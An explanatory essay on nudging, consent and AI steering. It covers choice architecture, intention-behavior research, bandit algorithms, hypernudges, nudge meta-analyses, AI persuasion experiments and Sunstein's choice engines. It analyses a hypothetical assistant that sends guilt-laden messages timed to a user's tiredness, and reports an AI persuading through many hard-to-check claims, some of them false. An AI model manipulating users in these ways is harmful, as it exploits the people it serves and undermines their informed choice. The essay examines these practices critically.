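# Nudging, Consent and Manipulation When AI Steers People Toward Their Stated Goals

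## Nudges, stated goals and the gap between saying and doing

Nudging means influencing what people do by changing how their options are arranged and presented, without removing any option or significantly changing its cost. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the word with their 2008 book *Nudge*, and from 2010 governments in Britain, Australia and elsewhere set up teams to apply the idea to public policy. Nudging is appealing largely because people often say they want to save money, exercise, eat less meat or spend less time on their phones, and then do something else. A stated goal is what a person says they want to do or be, whether or not they act on it, and the say–do gap is the difference between stated goals and behavior.

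An AI assistant with access to someone's messages, calendar and bank account can record her stated goals, detect when her behavior departs from them, and choose the wording and timing most likely to influence her. "Steering" is a neutral word for any such deliberate influence, whether by nudges or persuasion, and for good or ill. "Manipulation" is influence that wrongs a person by the way it affects her decision, and philosophers disagree about what makes an influence wrong in that way.

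### Choice architecture, nudges and defaults

Whenever one person offers options to another, the options have some order, some wording, and some result if the other person does nothing. Thaler and Sunstein call this arrangement the choice architecture, and whoever sets it the choice architect. Their stock example, which appears in *Libertarian Paternalism* (2003), is a company cafeteria whose director discovers that the order in which she sets out the food affects what customers eat. She may not want that influence, but she has to put the food in some order.

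A nudge is a change in choice architecture that predictably alters behavior without removing options or much changing incentives. If a cafeteria director moves the fruit ahead of the desserts and people eat more apples, she has nudged them. Thaler and Sunstein add in their 2008 book that a nudge must be easy and cheap to avoid, and a customer who wants cake can reach past the apples. They also accept a stronger version, in which diners must get up after the meal to fetch dessert from another place, so long as the desserts are not hard to find. The definition sets no exact distance at which this arrangement stops being a nudge, so the limit is a matter of degree.

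A default is the option a person gets if they do nothing. American employers that offer 401(k) retirement plans have traditionally asked new employees to fill in a form to join. Under automatic enrollment, employees receive the same information but join unless they opt out. In a study by Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea, which Thaler and Sunstein cite, this change raised initial enrollment from 49 to 86 percent. Where the employer also contributes, most employees eventually join under either rule, so part of the default's effect is that people join sooner.

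Thaler and Sunstein give two explanations for the size of such effects. One is inertia, since switching takes time and effort and people put it off. The other is that employees treat the default as a considered recommendation. Which explanation is right matters little to their argument, but it may matter a good deal for judging whether a default manipulates. An employee who takes the default as advice has at least weighed something, unlike one who never got round to the form.

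Unlike a nudge, an incentive changes what an option costs or pays, as a tax on cake or an employer's contribution to a retirement plan does. A ban removes the option, as when a cafeteria stops selling cake. Information gives the person a fact and leaves her to use it. The line between information and nudges is blurry, because Sunstein counts reminders, warnings and disclosure as nudges, alongside default rules. In *Misconceptions about nudges* he separates educative nudges, such as calorie labels, from noneducative ones, such as the layout of a cafeteria. The distinction is useful because a calorie label affects only diners who read it and care about calories, whereas the position of the fruit can affect someone who never notices it.

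### "As judged by themselves"

Libertarian paternalism is the view that it is acceptable to steer people toward what is better for them by their own judgment, if they can easily opt out. It is paternalistic because whoever designs the choice tries to make people better off by influencing what they choose, and libertarian because nobody has to go along.

In 2003 Thaler and Sunstein wanted "better off" to be measured "as objectively as possible", rather than assuming that whatever people choose is good for them. By 2008 their aim had become to make choosers better off "as judged by themselves". The new wording makes the person whose behavior changes, rather than the planner, the judge of whether they are better off. Sunstein (2016) points out in *As Judged by Themselves* that this standard applies only when no one else's welfare is at stake, and many nudges aim instead to reduce harm to others.

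Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, compares a good nudge to a GPS device, which picks the route to a destination the driver has chosen. He still calls this paternalism, because the device is supposed to know the way better than the driver does, but it is a paternalism of means and not of ends. He then sorts the cases into three kinds, which differ in how much the "as judged by themselves" clause can settle.

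The easy kind involves people who already know what they want. Edna, a professor, thinks joining her university's retirement plan is a terrific idea but has never got around to it. The university switches to automatic enrollment, and she stays in. She wanted to join beforehand and is glad afterward, so the nudge satisfies the clause. Another kind involves people with a self-control problem. Ted smokes, wishes he had never started, and quits after his government requires graphic images on cigarette packs. Sunstein describes Ted as both a planner, who has preferences about what he ought to want, and a doer, who reaches for the cigarette. The images help the planner.

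Cases are harder when the nudge itself produces the preference. Mary's employer enrolls her in a cheap health plan with thin coverage, and she likes it and has no interest in switching. She would have been equally happy if the default had been an expensive plan with generous coverage. The clause rules out any plan that Mary would regret, but it provides no way to choose between two that she would endorse, and Sunstein concedes that the choice architect then has to inquire somewhat directly into her welfare.

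In *Better off, as judged by themselves*, the economist Robert Sugden (2017) accuses Thaler and Sunstein of switching between two readings of "as judged by themselves". On one, the clause covers people who admit to a self-control problem, and Sugden suspects that few do. On the other, it covers whatever people would choose if they were free of error, which someone else has to work out. To test whether few people admit to such a problem, Sunstein asked about 200 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, whether they had any issue of self-control, and 70 percent agreed. He calls the test preliminary, and the result is weaker than it looks. Most of the 70 percent agreed only "somewhat", and the question began by telling respondents that many people believe they have such an issue, which is an appeal to a social norm of the kind Sunstein himself lists among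 nudges.

Sunstein's final standard is welfare, and he treats people's own judgments as a good but imperfect test of it. The clause therefore does not require anyone's consent, and nobody asked Edna before enrolling her.

### How often intentions become actions

Psychologists have studied the say–do gap for decades as the intention–behavior gap, usually by asking people what they intend to do and checking later whether they did it. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, report an average correlation of 0.53 between intentions and behavior across 422 studies, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. McDermott (2016) notes that, by the usual calculation, intentions then account for 28 percent of the variation in behavior. That is a strong relation by the standards of the field, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

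A correlation between intentions and behavior also cannot show what happens when somebody's intention changes, since a person who already saves every month will naturally say that she intends to. In *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, Webb and Sheeran (2006) therefore gathered 47 experimental tests in which one group received a treatment that strengthened its intentions and a control group did not. On average, the treatments changed intentions by 0.66 standard deviations but behavior by only 0.36. The gap was larger for exercise, where McDermott cites a later meta-analysis that found effects of 0.45 on intentions and 0.15 on behavior.

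Sheeran divided people by whether they intended to act and whether they did. Nearly all of the mismatch between intention and action came from people who intended to act and did not, whom he calls inclined abstainers. Prestwich et al. (2015) give his figures for exercise, condom use and cancer screening. In the median study, 47 percent of those who meant to act failed to, while only 7 percent of those who did not mean to act did so anyway. For physical activity, a later meta-analysis put the share of intenders who fail to act at 46 percent. Jackson's *There remains a significant intention-behavior gap in physical activity* (2023) summarizes a more recent one that put it at 47.6 percent. *From Intention to Enactment* (2026) reports, from students' self-reports, that more than a third of Chinese undergraduates who intended to exercise regularly did not. Sheeran and Webb conclude that people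 turn intentions into action about half the time.

"About half" is a fair rule of thumb for groups of people and health habits, but a poorer guide to one person on one evening. In *Beyond the cross‐section*, Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues (2025) object that researchers often ask a vague question, such as whether someone intends to exercise regularly over the next six months, and then count the minutes that person exercised last week. This mismatch makes intentions look less effective than they are. They also note that intentions change, and cite one study in which about half of the variation in people's intentions to be active was within the same person over time, rather than stable differences between people. Some apparent failures may therefore be changes of mind. Sheeran and Webb likewise list second thoughts at the moment of acting among the causes of the gap, and conclude that the best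 sign that someone will act on an intention is that it stays the same over time.

Most of the other causes are more mundane. People forget. In one experiment, 8 percent of young, healthy participants forgot an intended action after a delay of five seconds, and 24 percent did when something divided their attention. People also put things off, or give in to a temptation and find a justification for it. Few check their bank balances regularly. Webb and his co-workers call this kind of avoidance the ostrich problem and attribute it to people's wish to keep a good opinion of themselves.

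Two remedies have a fair amount of evidence. One is the if-then plan, in which a person decides in advance how to respond to a cue ("if my pay arrives, then I will move the money"). In a meta-analysis of 94 studies, people who made such plans did better than people who only had the intention, by 0.65 standard deviations. The other is keeping track of progress. Across 138 interventions that got people to do this much more often, behavior improved by 0.40 standard deviations. Neither figure is specific to saving.

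### A woman who wants to save

Suppose that a woman tells an AI assistant that she wants to save a fixed sum every month. Most months she does not. The assistant can read her calendar and has access to her bank account, and it could do any of five things:

1. **Nothing.** Her pay stays in her current account until she moves it or spends it. This too is a default, though one that her bank set and not the assistant.
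2. **Send a reminder on payday.** If she simply forgets, this may be all she needs. She still has to make the transfer herself.
3. **Prompt her to make a plan.** The assistant asks when she will move the money and what usually gets in the way, and she composes an if-then plan of her own.
4. **Set up an automatic transfer that she can cancel.** The money now moves unless she stops it, so that forgetting and procrastination work in favor of saving. Thaler and Sunstein describe a program along these lines, Save More Tomorrow, which raises employees' retirement contributions at each pay rise. In the first company to use it, those who joined went from saving 3.5 percent of their pay to 11.6 percent in a little over two years. They had volunteered, so they were probably keener to save than their colleagues, and the figure cannot show what the program would do for people who had not asked for it.
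5. **Send a guilt-laden message on evenings when she is tired.** The assistant infers from her calendar and the hour that her resistance is low, and writes to her then about the people she is letting down.

The guilt-laden message is the one most people would object to, but the definitions above do little to distinguish it from the others. It removes no option, changes no price, and can be deleted in a second. It also steers her toward the sum she named herself. If it works, she may be glad of it a year later, as Edna was glad of her pension. An objection has to rest on something else, perhaps the way the message uses her tiredness or the fact that she never agreed to it.

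It also matters who is behind the steering. The woman is the person steered. The commissioner orders or pays for the steering, and may be the woman herself, a bank that wants her deposits or an employer that runs a savings scheme. The designer is the company that builds the assistant and decides what it may do. The system is the assistant, which may compose a message that neither the commissioner nor the designer has ever read. In the cafeteria, one director both orders and designs the layout, and the counter does not compose messages. In *Choosing How We Make Choices*, a review of Sunstein's work on the ethics of nudging, Bagchi (2017) observes that someone has to decide the direction in which people are nudged. The woman seems to have decided it when she named her savings goal, but she said nothing about the means. The same automatic transfer could come at her own request, at her bank's,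 or on the assistant's initiative.

The dispute over AI steering comes down to which of the five options in cases like hers help the person do what she said she wanted, which manipulate her, and whose permission each one needs.

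## How an AI system steers a person toward a goal, and how well it works

An AI assistant steers a person toward a goal by repeating a cycle of six steps. The first is to state the goal in a form the assistant can check. For the woman who wants to save, "I want to save every month" is too vague for software to act on, so the assistant might turn it into a transfer of $200 to her savings account before the month ends. Choosing that measure takes judgment. If the assistant tracked her overall balance instead, a month in which she put aside $200 and ran up $300 on a credit card would count as a failure.

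The assistant then monitors her bank account and calendar and predicts how likely she is to miss this month's transfer. Past records may show that she usually misses it after eating out a lot in the week after payday. If the risk looks high, the assistant chooses an action, and at the end of the month it checks whether the money moved. It uses the result to update its estimate of what works on her, which guides its choice the next month.

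The effect of a reminder is hard to measure because she might have saved that month anyway. The only way to tell whether it helped is to compare months with a reminder to similar months without one, so the assistant has to withhold some reminders, including in months when one might have helped her.

### How the system chooses what to send

A common method for making this choice is the contextual bandit, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing several machines with unknown odds has to divide her coins between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might turn out to be better. "Contextual" means that the best machine can change with the circumstances, such as the day of the month or how tired she is.

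Health researchers use bandits in just-in-time adaptive interventions, which are phone-based programs that try to offer support when a person needs it and can act on it. An early example is HeartSteps, a walking app that researchers began testing in the 2010s. The first version chose at random, several times a day, whether to suggest some activity, which let the researchers measure the suggestions' effects. A later version used a bandit algorithm to decide.

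The rule is short. In context x, choose the action a that maximizes

r(x, a) − λc(a)

Here x is everything the system has recorded about the person and the moment, and r(x, a) is the estimated chance that action a succeeds in that context. The designer assigns each action a penalty, c(a), which can stand for money, annoyance or harm to the person. λ (lambda) sets how heavily penalties count, and when λ is zero, only success counts.

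The figures in the table below are invented and describe one month for the woman who wants to save, with λ set to 1. The automatic transfer is not listed because she would set it up only once.

| Action | Chance that she saves | Cost | Chance minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Reminder | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Prompt to make a plan | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Guilt-laden message | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.37 |

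Without the cost term, the system sends the guilt-laden message, because 0.47 is the highest chance on the list. Adding the term makes it send the prompt instead. Her goal is the same in both cases. The cases differ in the objective, the quantity the system maximizes, which the designer wrote without her input.

A cost of 0.10 means that the designer would accept a ten-point drop in her chance of saving to spare her the message. The choice depends closely on that number. If the designer had set the cost of guilt at 0.05, the message would again have scored higher, 0.42 to 0.41. Lowering λ below about 0.56 while keeping the costs the same has the same effect. Her bank records show whether the money moved but not how she felt when she read the message, so someone has to choose the figure by asking her or guessing.

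Suppose the system follows the rule in 90 percent of months and explores in the other 10 percent, picking one of the four actions at random to keep its estimates accurate. The random picks alone would send her the guilt-laden message in 2.5 percent of months. That is about once every 40 months for her, but about 250 people every month among 10,000 users. A penalty on the message makes it rarer but does not rule it out, so a designer who wants nobody to get it has to remove it from the list of actions.

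One person also supplies very little data. Telling a success rate of 0.42 from one of 0.47 with the usual statistical confidence takes around 1,500 monthly observations of each message, and the woman provides twelve a year. The system therefore has to pool her record with many other people's, and its early estimates for her will mostly describe users who resemble her.

A plain bandit also optimizes only for the immediate result of each action. If guilt gets her to save in March and to mute the assistant in April, the bandit records a success in March and doesn't count the muting against it. Methods that plan over a longer sequence of actions can account for such delayed effects, but they need even more data.

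### Hypernudges and adaptive choice architectures

The legal scholar Karen Yeung coined the best-known term for this kind of steering in *‘Hypernudge’* (2017). A hypernudge is a nudge that software personalizes from data and keeps adjusting to the person's responses. Yeung compares a speed hump with the navigation in Google Maps. Neither forces the driver to do anything, but the hump is the same for everyone and slows an ambulance as much as a speeding car, whereas Google Maps uses live data on the driver's position and the traffic to recalculate the route whenever the driver ignores a direction. In practice, a hypernudge is usually a changing arrangement of many nudges.

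Yeung draws on theories of regulation, which hold that any system of control has three parts: a way of gathering information, a standard to meet, and a way of changing behavior. A speed hump's standard is fixed when it is built. In a hypernudge, all three parts run continuously, and the adjustments go in three directions. The person's choices change what she sees next. Data about her flows back to the choice architect, who can store it and reuse it for other purposes. Trends across the population also change what each person sees.

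Two of these features matter for the woman who wants to save. Her data can be reused, so a bank that learns on which evenings she gives in most easily could use that knowledge to sell her a loan. The standard can also change. If the assistant raises her target to $250 after a few good months, and then to $300, she may end up steered toward a sum she never named.

Susser, in *Invisible Influence*, reaches a similar idea by imagining Thaler and Sunstein's cafeteria arranged differently for each customer. That would be hard to do with real food, but websites and apps do it routinely, and he calls the result an adaptive choice architecture. His main worry is that people do not notice it, because once they are used to a tool, they attend to what they are doing with it and not to the tool itself. Personalization probably makes this worse, because customers at an ordinary counter can compare what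 they saw, but nobody else sees the screen that an app arranges for one user.

Susser takes one of his examples from Sax and colleagues. A user had installed the fitness app Garmin Connect with the stated goal of getting healthier. When the app detected that she had walked less than usual, it showed her a graph of the decline next to a list of "10 Healthy Work Habits". One of the ten was an advertisement for a $40 sleep program, so the app used her drop in activity as an occasion to sell her something.

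Yeung calls hypernudging extraordinarily strong because of how the systems work and how many people they reach. One change by Facebook, for example, can affect millions of users at once. How much such steering changes what people do is an empirical question, and ordinary nudges are the best place to start because researchers have tested them the longest.

### How much ordinary nudges change behavior

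The most cited estimate comes from *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021), which pooled 447 measured effects from 212 publications. The average was 0.43 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. Mertens and colleagues also found that positive results were overrepresented in the literature, a bias they called moderate.

Publication bias strongly affects estimates of how well nudges work. Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, and small studies reach statistical significance mainly when they overestimate the effect. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. Their method combines several statistical models of how results go missing and gives most weight to those that best predict the data. The average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04. The table shows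 the results for all nudges, for Mertens and colleagues' three types, and for nudges about money.

| Nudges | Average before correction | Average after correction |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Information (such as labels) | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Structure (such as defaults) | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Assistance (such as reminders) | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Finance, all types | 0.23 | 0.00 |

The figure for structure is very uncertain, with a plausible range from 0.00 to 0.43. The finance row shows an average effect near zero, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to help the woman save. But pension membership jumped under automatic enrollment, so the average is evidently a poor guide to how well any particular nudge works.

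Maier and colleagues accept that some nudges may work even where the average effect is nil, since they found signs in every category except finance that effects vary from study to study. They later wrote in Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder* that with hindsight they would have titled their letter "No Overall Evidence". *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) used a different correction and got an average of about −0.01. *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) describes a later synthesis of 14 meta-analyses, covering some 30 million participants, in which a small positive average again became indistinguishable from zero once the researchers corrected for bias.

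The Replication Index blog post *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) challenges these corrections. Of the published effects, 91 percent are positive. The correction models assume that the true effects of nudges follow a symmetrical bell curve. If that curve is centered near zero, almost half of all nudges must backfire, and those failures must be missing from the literature because researchers never published them. But the data would look the same if most nudges did very little, a few did a lot, and hardly any backfired. Even under the models' assumptions, nudges that work in the intended direction have an average effect of 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the model.

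The post also shows that some of the inputs are odd. The largest effect in the collection, 3.08 standard deviations, comes from a cafeteria that served bigger portions on some days. Many customers finished the whole dish and so got identical scores, which shrank the standard deviation and inflated the result. Measured by the calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80 standard deviations. A bigger portion also may not count as a nudge.

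Another way to avoid publication bias is to collect every trial an organization ran, including the unpublished ones. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) does this for two of the largest nudge units in the United States, teams that apply behavioral research for governments. Across 126 randomized trials with 23 million people, a nudge raised take-up of whatever the agency was promoting by an average of 1.4 percentage points, an 8 percent increase. The average in academic journals was 8.7 points. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of the difference to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences in the nudges themselves. In *Meaningless Means #2*, Uri, Joe and Leif (2022) object to the 8.7 figure because such averages include invalid tests and combine results that have no common measure. This objection applies mostly to the academic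 average. The government figure is more trustworthy because it covers all the trials these units ran, though it also averages over very different nudges.

The invented figures for the woman's savings are high because they assume that a simple reminder produces a gain of six points, about four times the average in the government trials. She does have an advantage over the people in those trials because she asked for help with something she wants. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review of research on emotion and self-control, reports that a nudge's effect depends on whether people already wanted the option it favors. If that holds generally, steering can do more for people with a sincere goal than average effects suggest, and less for everyone else.

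### Whether personalized steering wears off

None of the trials above used generative AI, which can produce a different message, picture or video for each person. *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested one use of it. The researchers filmed fit volunteers exercising and used face-swapping software to put each participant's face on the body type that participant had chosen as ideal. Participants watched their 30- to 40-second video, then held a wall-sit (a squat with the back against a wall) for as long as they could and did as many crunches as they could.

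In the first study, 28 people exercised daily for a week. One group watched the videos, another heard encouragement in a cloned version of their own voice, and a control group got neither. By the end of the week, the video group was well ahead on crunches, but its lead on the wall-sit was too uncertain to draw a conclusion from. The audio had no measurable benefit. Several people said the voice distracted them and sounded funny or unlike their own.

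The second study dropped the audio and ran for four weeks with 31 people, 18 of whom had taken part in the first. In the last week, the video group's improvement over its first-day scores exceeded the control group's by 31 percentage points on the wall-sit and 28 on crunches. The video group still had an advantage, but it had improved quickly at first and more slowly from the second week, and in the final week the two groups improved at about the same pace. Interest and enjoyment peaked around days five to seven. One participant said he lost interest because the videos were so repetitive. The researchers suggest that the video stops working as a stimulus but leaves people with a personal standard they keep trying to meet.

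That interpretation is plausible, but the study is too small to establish it. Only 15 of the 31 participants were still taking part at the end. The control group watched no video of anyone, so it is unclear whether the participant's own face mattered or whether any short exercise video would have worked as well. In the first study, the researchers also considered physical condition when assigning people to groups, so assignment was not purely random. The videos did not adapt to the user's progress, so the study tested a personalized nudge and not the full cycle of measuring and updating. One participant doubled his crunches and still found the standard in the video out of reach. The researchers also chose the exercises, so the study provides little evidence about coaching toward goals that people set for themselves.

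### How persuasive AI is in conversation

Experiments on persuasion have been much larger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four, with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. The AI raised agreement by about 13 points more than a neutral chat did, compared with 4.7 points for ordinary people and 8.3 for elite debaters. The debaters, four of them world champions, did worse than the AI even though they had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and stood to win up to £1,000.

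Hackenburg and colleagues then looked for the source of the AI's advantage. When they limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. It made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation under these limits and about 37 without them. Across all the human and AI groups, persuasion correlated closely with the number of claims and less closely with the number of accurate claims. Participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false. Yeung and Susser worried about a different kind of power, based on data about each person's habits and weak spots. An assistant may not need such data, such as when a person is tired, if it can give her more reasons than she can check.

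People can agree with a proposal without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment used money. Participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 professional canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The AI, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had instructions to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

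Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

The donation result is the closest to steering toward a savings goal, but the two differ considerably. No participant had said that they wanted to give to charity but kept failing to. Giving away part of an unexpected pound is also much easier than saving $200 of one's pay every month. The experiment does show that a ten-minute conversation with an AI can change what people immediately do with small sums, and by more than a professional fundraiser can.

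An assistant could try to make up for the fading by talking to her every month. The fitness study gives some reason to expect that repetition would weaken the effect, although people tire of an identical video sooner than of a varied conversation. For saving, one conversation could avoid both problems by getting her to set up the automatic transfer while she is still persuaded, since the transfer needs no further persuasion.

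## The case for steering: libertarian paternalism and AI choice engines

An automatic transfer is the kind of steering Thaler and Sunstein defend most confidently. They argue that people who arrange others' choices inevitably influence those choices, so they may as well help. They add that people make predictable mistakes that leave them worse off, and that anyone who dislikes the result can opt out. Sunstein has since applied the argument to AI systems that recommend what to buy and how to save.

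### Some arrangement always exists

In their 2003 paper, Thaler and Sunstein describe a cafeteria director who can arrange the food in the order she thinks will leave her customers best off, at random, or in the order that will make them as fat as possible. They admit that the first option is paternalistic, but ask who would recommend either of the others. Similarly, an employer has to choose a default for employees who never return the pension form, and leaving them out of the plan is also a default.

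Some influence on people's choices is unavoidable, but whoever has that influence doesn't have to pick the direction. An employer can require every new employee to state a retirement contribution rate by a deadline, which is known as active choice. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, describe a large company that switched from active choice to an ordinary opt-in form. Three months after employees joined, participation was 28 percentage points higher under active choice than under the opt-in form, which took two and a half years to reach the same level. Requiring an answer therefore also influences people, as Thaler and Sunstein would expect, but the employees chose their contribution rates themselves.

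The argument from inevitability also covers less of what an AI assistant does than of what a cafeteria does. If someone asks an assistant which car to buy, it has to list one car first. But it does not have to message a woman at ten in the evening or learn which evenings she is tired. Because defaults and rankings are inevitable, there is good reason to think carefully about them. Messages the assistant could choose not to send need a different defense, which is that they do the person good.

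### Costs that fall on a later self

An internality is a cost that a person's present choice imposes on her future self. Sunstein explains internalities mainly by present bias, the tendency to give the future less weight than any reasonable discount rate would justify. Retirement saving looks like an example. Beshears and colleagues surveyed employees of a large American company in 2001. Of the respondents, 68 percent thought they were saving too little and 24 percent planned to save more soon, but only 3 percent did.

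For cars, Sunstein relies on a study by Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues of how buyers responded when misstated fuel economy figures were corrected. Buyers behaved as if a dollar of future fuel costs mattered only as much as 16 to 39 cents on the purchase price. Suppose that a hybrid costs $2,000 more than a similar gasoline car and saves 4 cents of fuel per mile. For someone who drives 15,000 miles a year for ten years, the savings are worth about $4,870 today, at 4 percent interest. A buyer as shortsighted as those in the study would value them at between $780 and $1,900, so she would choose the gasoline car and end up $2,870 worse off overall.

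Sunstein acknowledges that the evidence on car buyers is mixed. Some studies find that buyers switch to more efficient cars when gasoline prices rise, which suggests that they consider fuel costs. In others, telling buyers about fuel economy did not change what they bought. That could mean that they had already taken it into account, or that the information was too weak to overcome present bias. Sunstein accepts that anyone who uses present bias to justify an intervention must first show that the bias exists.

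Sunstein also assumes that a person is one self over time. Someone might instead regard his future self as a different person who deserves less of his concern, and on that view neglecting his future self is no mistake. Sunstein notes this possibility and sets it aside. The objection may not help opponents of steering much, though, because costs imposed on a different person start to look like harm to others, which is a more widely accepted reason to interfere.

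In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Sunstein suggests a working presumption for separating mistakes from unusual tastes. Outsiders should treat each person as the best judge of her own good if she is adequately informed and sufficiently free of bias. He would check this by asking what people choose when they are informed, when they must choose actively, when they are free of a bias such as unrealistic optimism, and when they attend to everything relevant. Researchers can answer some of these questions by experiment, but the answers describe groups, and someone who differs from the average informed chooser may simply want something else.

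### Save More Tomorrow and the right to opt out

The best example of steering people toward a goal they already hold is Save More Tomorrow, a program Thaler designed with the economist Shlomo Benartzi that raises retirement contributions at each pay rise. Employees agree to the increases in advance, which is easier for people with present bias because they give up nothing today. In *Behavioral Economics and the Retirement Savings Crisis*, Benartzi and Thaler (2013) explain that the program also accounts for loss aversion and inertia. People dislike losses more than they enjoy equal gains, but the extra saving comes out of a raise, so they never see their pay fall. Once they join, they stay in until their contributions reach a preset limit or they opt out, so inertia keeps them saving.

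*Save More Tomorrow* reports that at the first company to try the plan, 78 percent of those offered it joined, and 80 percent of those who joined were still in it after the fourth raise. Their average saving rate reached 11.6 percent of pay after a little over two years and 13.6 percent after 40 months. The plan uses the same weaknesses that had kept people from saving, but only after they have agreed to it. That makes it a stronger case for steering than automatic enrollment, in which the employer acts first and the employee can object later.

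Other employers then adopted the program, and the SECURE 2.0 Act of 2022 made a version of it law, requiring most new 401(k) plans in the United States to automatically enroll employees and raise their contributions. Employees can still opt out, but they no longer have to sign up. Employees at the first company had volunteered, so the results there provide only limited support for the legal requirement.

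Automatic enrollment relies on the right to opt out to protect people whom the default doesn't suit. Beshears and colleagues found that this protection is imperfect. They studied a company that raised its default contribution from 3 to 6 percent of pay, where 6 percent was the lowest rate that earned the full employer match. The table shows what employees were contributing 15 to 24 months after joining.

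| Default rate | Contributing 3 percent | Contributing 6 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 28 percent of employees | 24 percent of employees |
| 6 percent | 4 percent of employees | 49 percent of employees |

Many employees under the lower default missed out on money from their employer that they could have had by changing a setting. A low default can also reduce saving by people who would have chosen a higher rate on their own. Inertia makes defaults effective, but it also keeps people in defaults that are wrong for them. Sunstein concedes in *Brave New World?* (2025) that automatic enrollment might not help the people who benefit from being enrolled, because they would have joined anyway, while harming others who never get round to opting out.

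People undo some of the steering over time. In the first year, automatic enrollment at four large employers had the same effect as raising contributions by 2.2 percent of pay. Beshears and colleagues cut this estimate to 1.8 after looking at five years, because employees under opt-in plans caught up. It fell to 1.5 after they allowed for employer contributions that people forfeit by leaving early, and to 0.6 after they counted the money people withdraw when they change jobs. They found a similar decline for automatic increases in contributions. In Britain, each month of automatic enrollment added £32 to £38 to a worker's pension and £7 to her unsecured debt. These figures suggest that opting out works to some extent, though they could also be used to argue that steering fails. As Beshears and colleagues point out, a person between jobs may need cash more than a pension.

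### What a choice engine would do

A single default doesn't suit everyone, so Sunstein proposes varying it from person to person. A choice engine is software that asks a person about herself and her preferences and then recommends one or more options. If she wants a laptop that costs less than $1,200, weighs under three pounds and runs for eight hours, it finds a few that qualify. Sunstein made the case for AI versions in *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024), citing gains to consumers in money, health, safety and time. *Brave New World?* and *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a chapter of his book *Manipulation*, add that the law might authorize or require such engines, and that the engines might also take account of harm to other people.

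To help someone choose a car, the engine would ask about the buyer's habits, tastes and values, and would count the cost of running each car as well as its price. It might label three options Good, Better and Best and explain the ranking, or show a single car as "Best For You" and reveal the others on request. It could also price the carbon emissions. Sunstein uses $100 a ton as an illustration and suggests that the engine might show the ranking with and without that cost. Buyers could choose between a simple version and one that explains everything, or the engine could predict which one they would want.

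The hybrid example shows why it helps to ask. The table uses invented figures to compare three buyers who each consider paying $2,000 more for the hybrid. The interest rate is what the buyer could earn or would have to pay on that $2,000.

| Buyer | Fuel savings in today's money | Better car on cost |
|---|---|---|
| Drives 15,000 miles a year, 4 percent interest | $4,870 | Hybrid |
| Drives 3,000 miles a year, 4 percent interest | $970 | Gasoline |
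| Drives 15,000 miles a year, borrows at 30 percent | $1,850 | Gasoline |

A rule that steered everyone toward the hybrid would help only the first buyer. The third buyer is right to refuse the hybrid, but she would look shortsighted to an engine that had data on how far she drove and none on her finances. Correcting a bias therefore requires a lot of information about the person, some of which she may not want to give to a company that sells cars.

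Sunstein supports personalization with evidence that uniform interventions often reach the wrong people. Calorie labels seem to have more effect on people with good self-control than on people who struggle with it. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks show the same pattern, and the average person in one large sample would have paid about $1 to avoid seeing them. Some households would pay not to receive reports on their energy use. An intervention can improve average behavior but leave people worse off overall if it mostly makes those who need help feel ashamed. Even a fairly modest form of personalization, such as sending the energy reports only to households that want them, would be an improvement.

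The argument is more convincing about what an engine could do than about whether one exists. In 2024, Sunstein asked ChatGPT for mid-size cars with good fuel economy and judged the answer "pretty good". ChatGPT listed seven models with their mileage and invited him to add preferences, but it gave no prices and didn't ask how far he drove, so it could not have distinguished the three buyers in the table. Newer systems could ask such questions, but only a test on real buyers could show whether they would then give good advice.

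### Engines that the law requires

Sunstein's case for legal backing starts from fuel economy standards. In 2012, the US Department of Transportation estimated that new standards would bring $633 billion in benefits over fifteen years, including $529 billion in fuel savings for drivers. Most of that benefit is doubtful if buyers already weigh fuel savings properly, because they then had reasons to prefer less efficient cars. But if present bias leads them to undervalue the savings, the standards correct a costly mistake. Sunstein finds this second explanation plausible, and thinks standards might then do more good than a carbon tax, even though a tax is the cheaper way to cut emissions.

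But a standard applies equally to someone who drives 3,000 miles a year and someone who drives 15,000. Choice engines might replace some mandates, or help people choose within the range that a mandate allows. The case for requiring choice engines would be strongest where people's mistakes are large and their needs differ widely. Sunstein leaves the form of such a law open. It could require sellers to offer an engine, or also require the engine to discourage some purchases.

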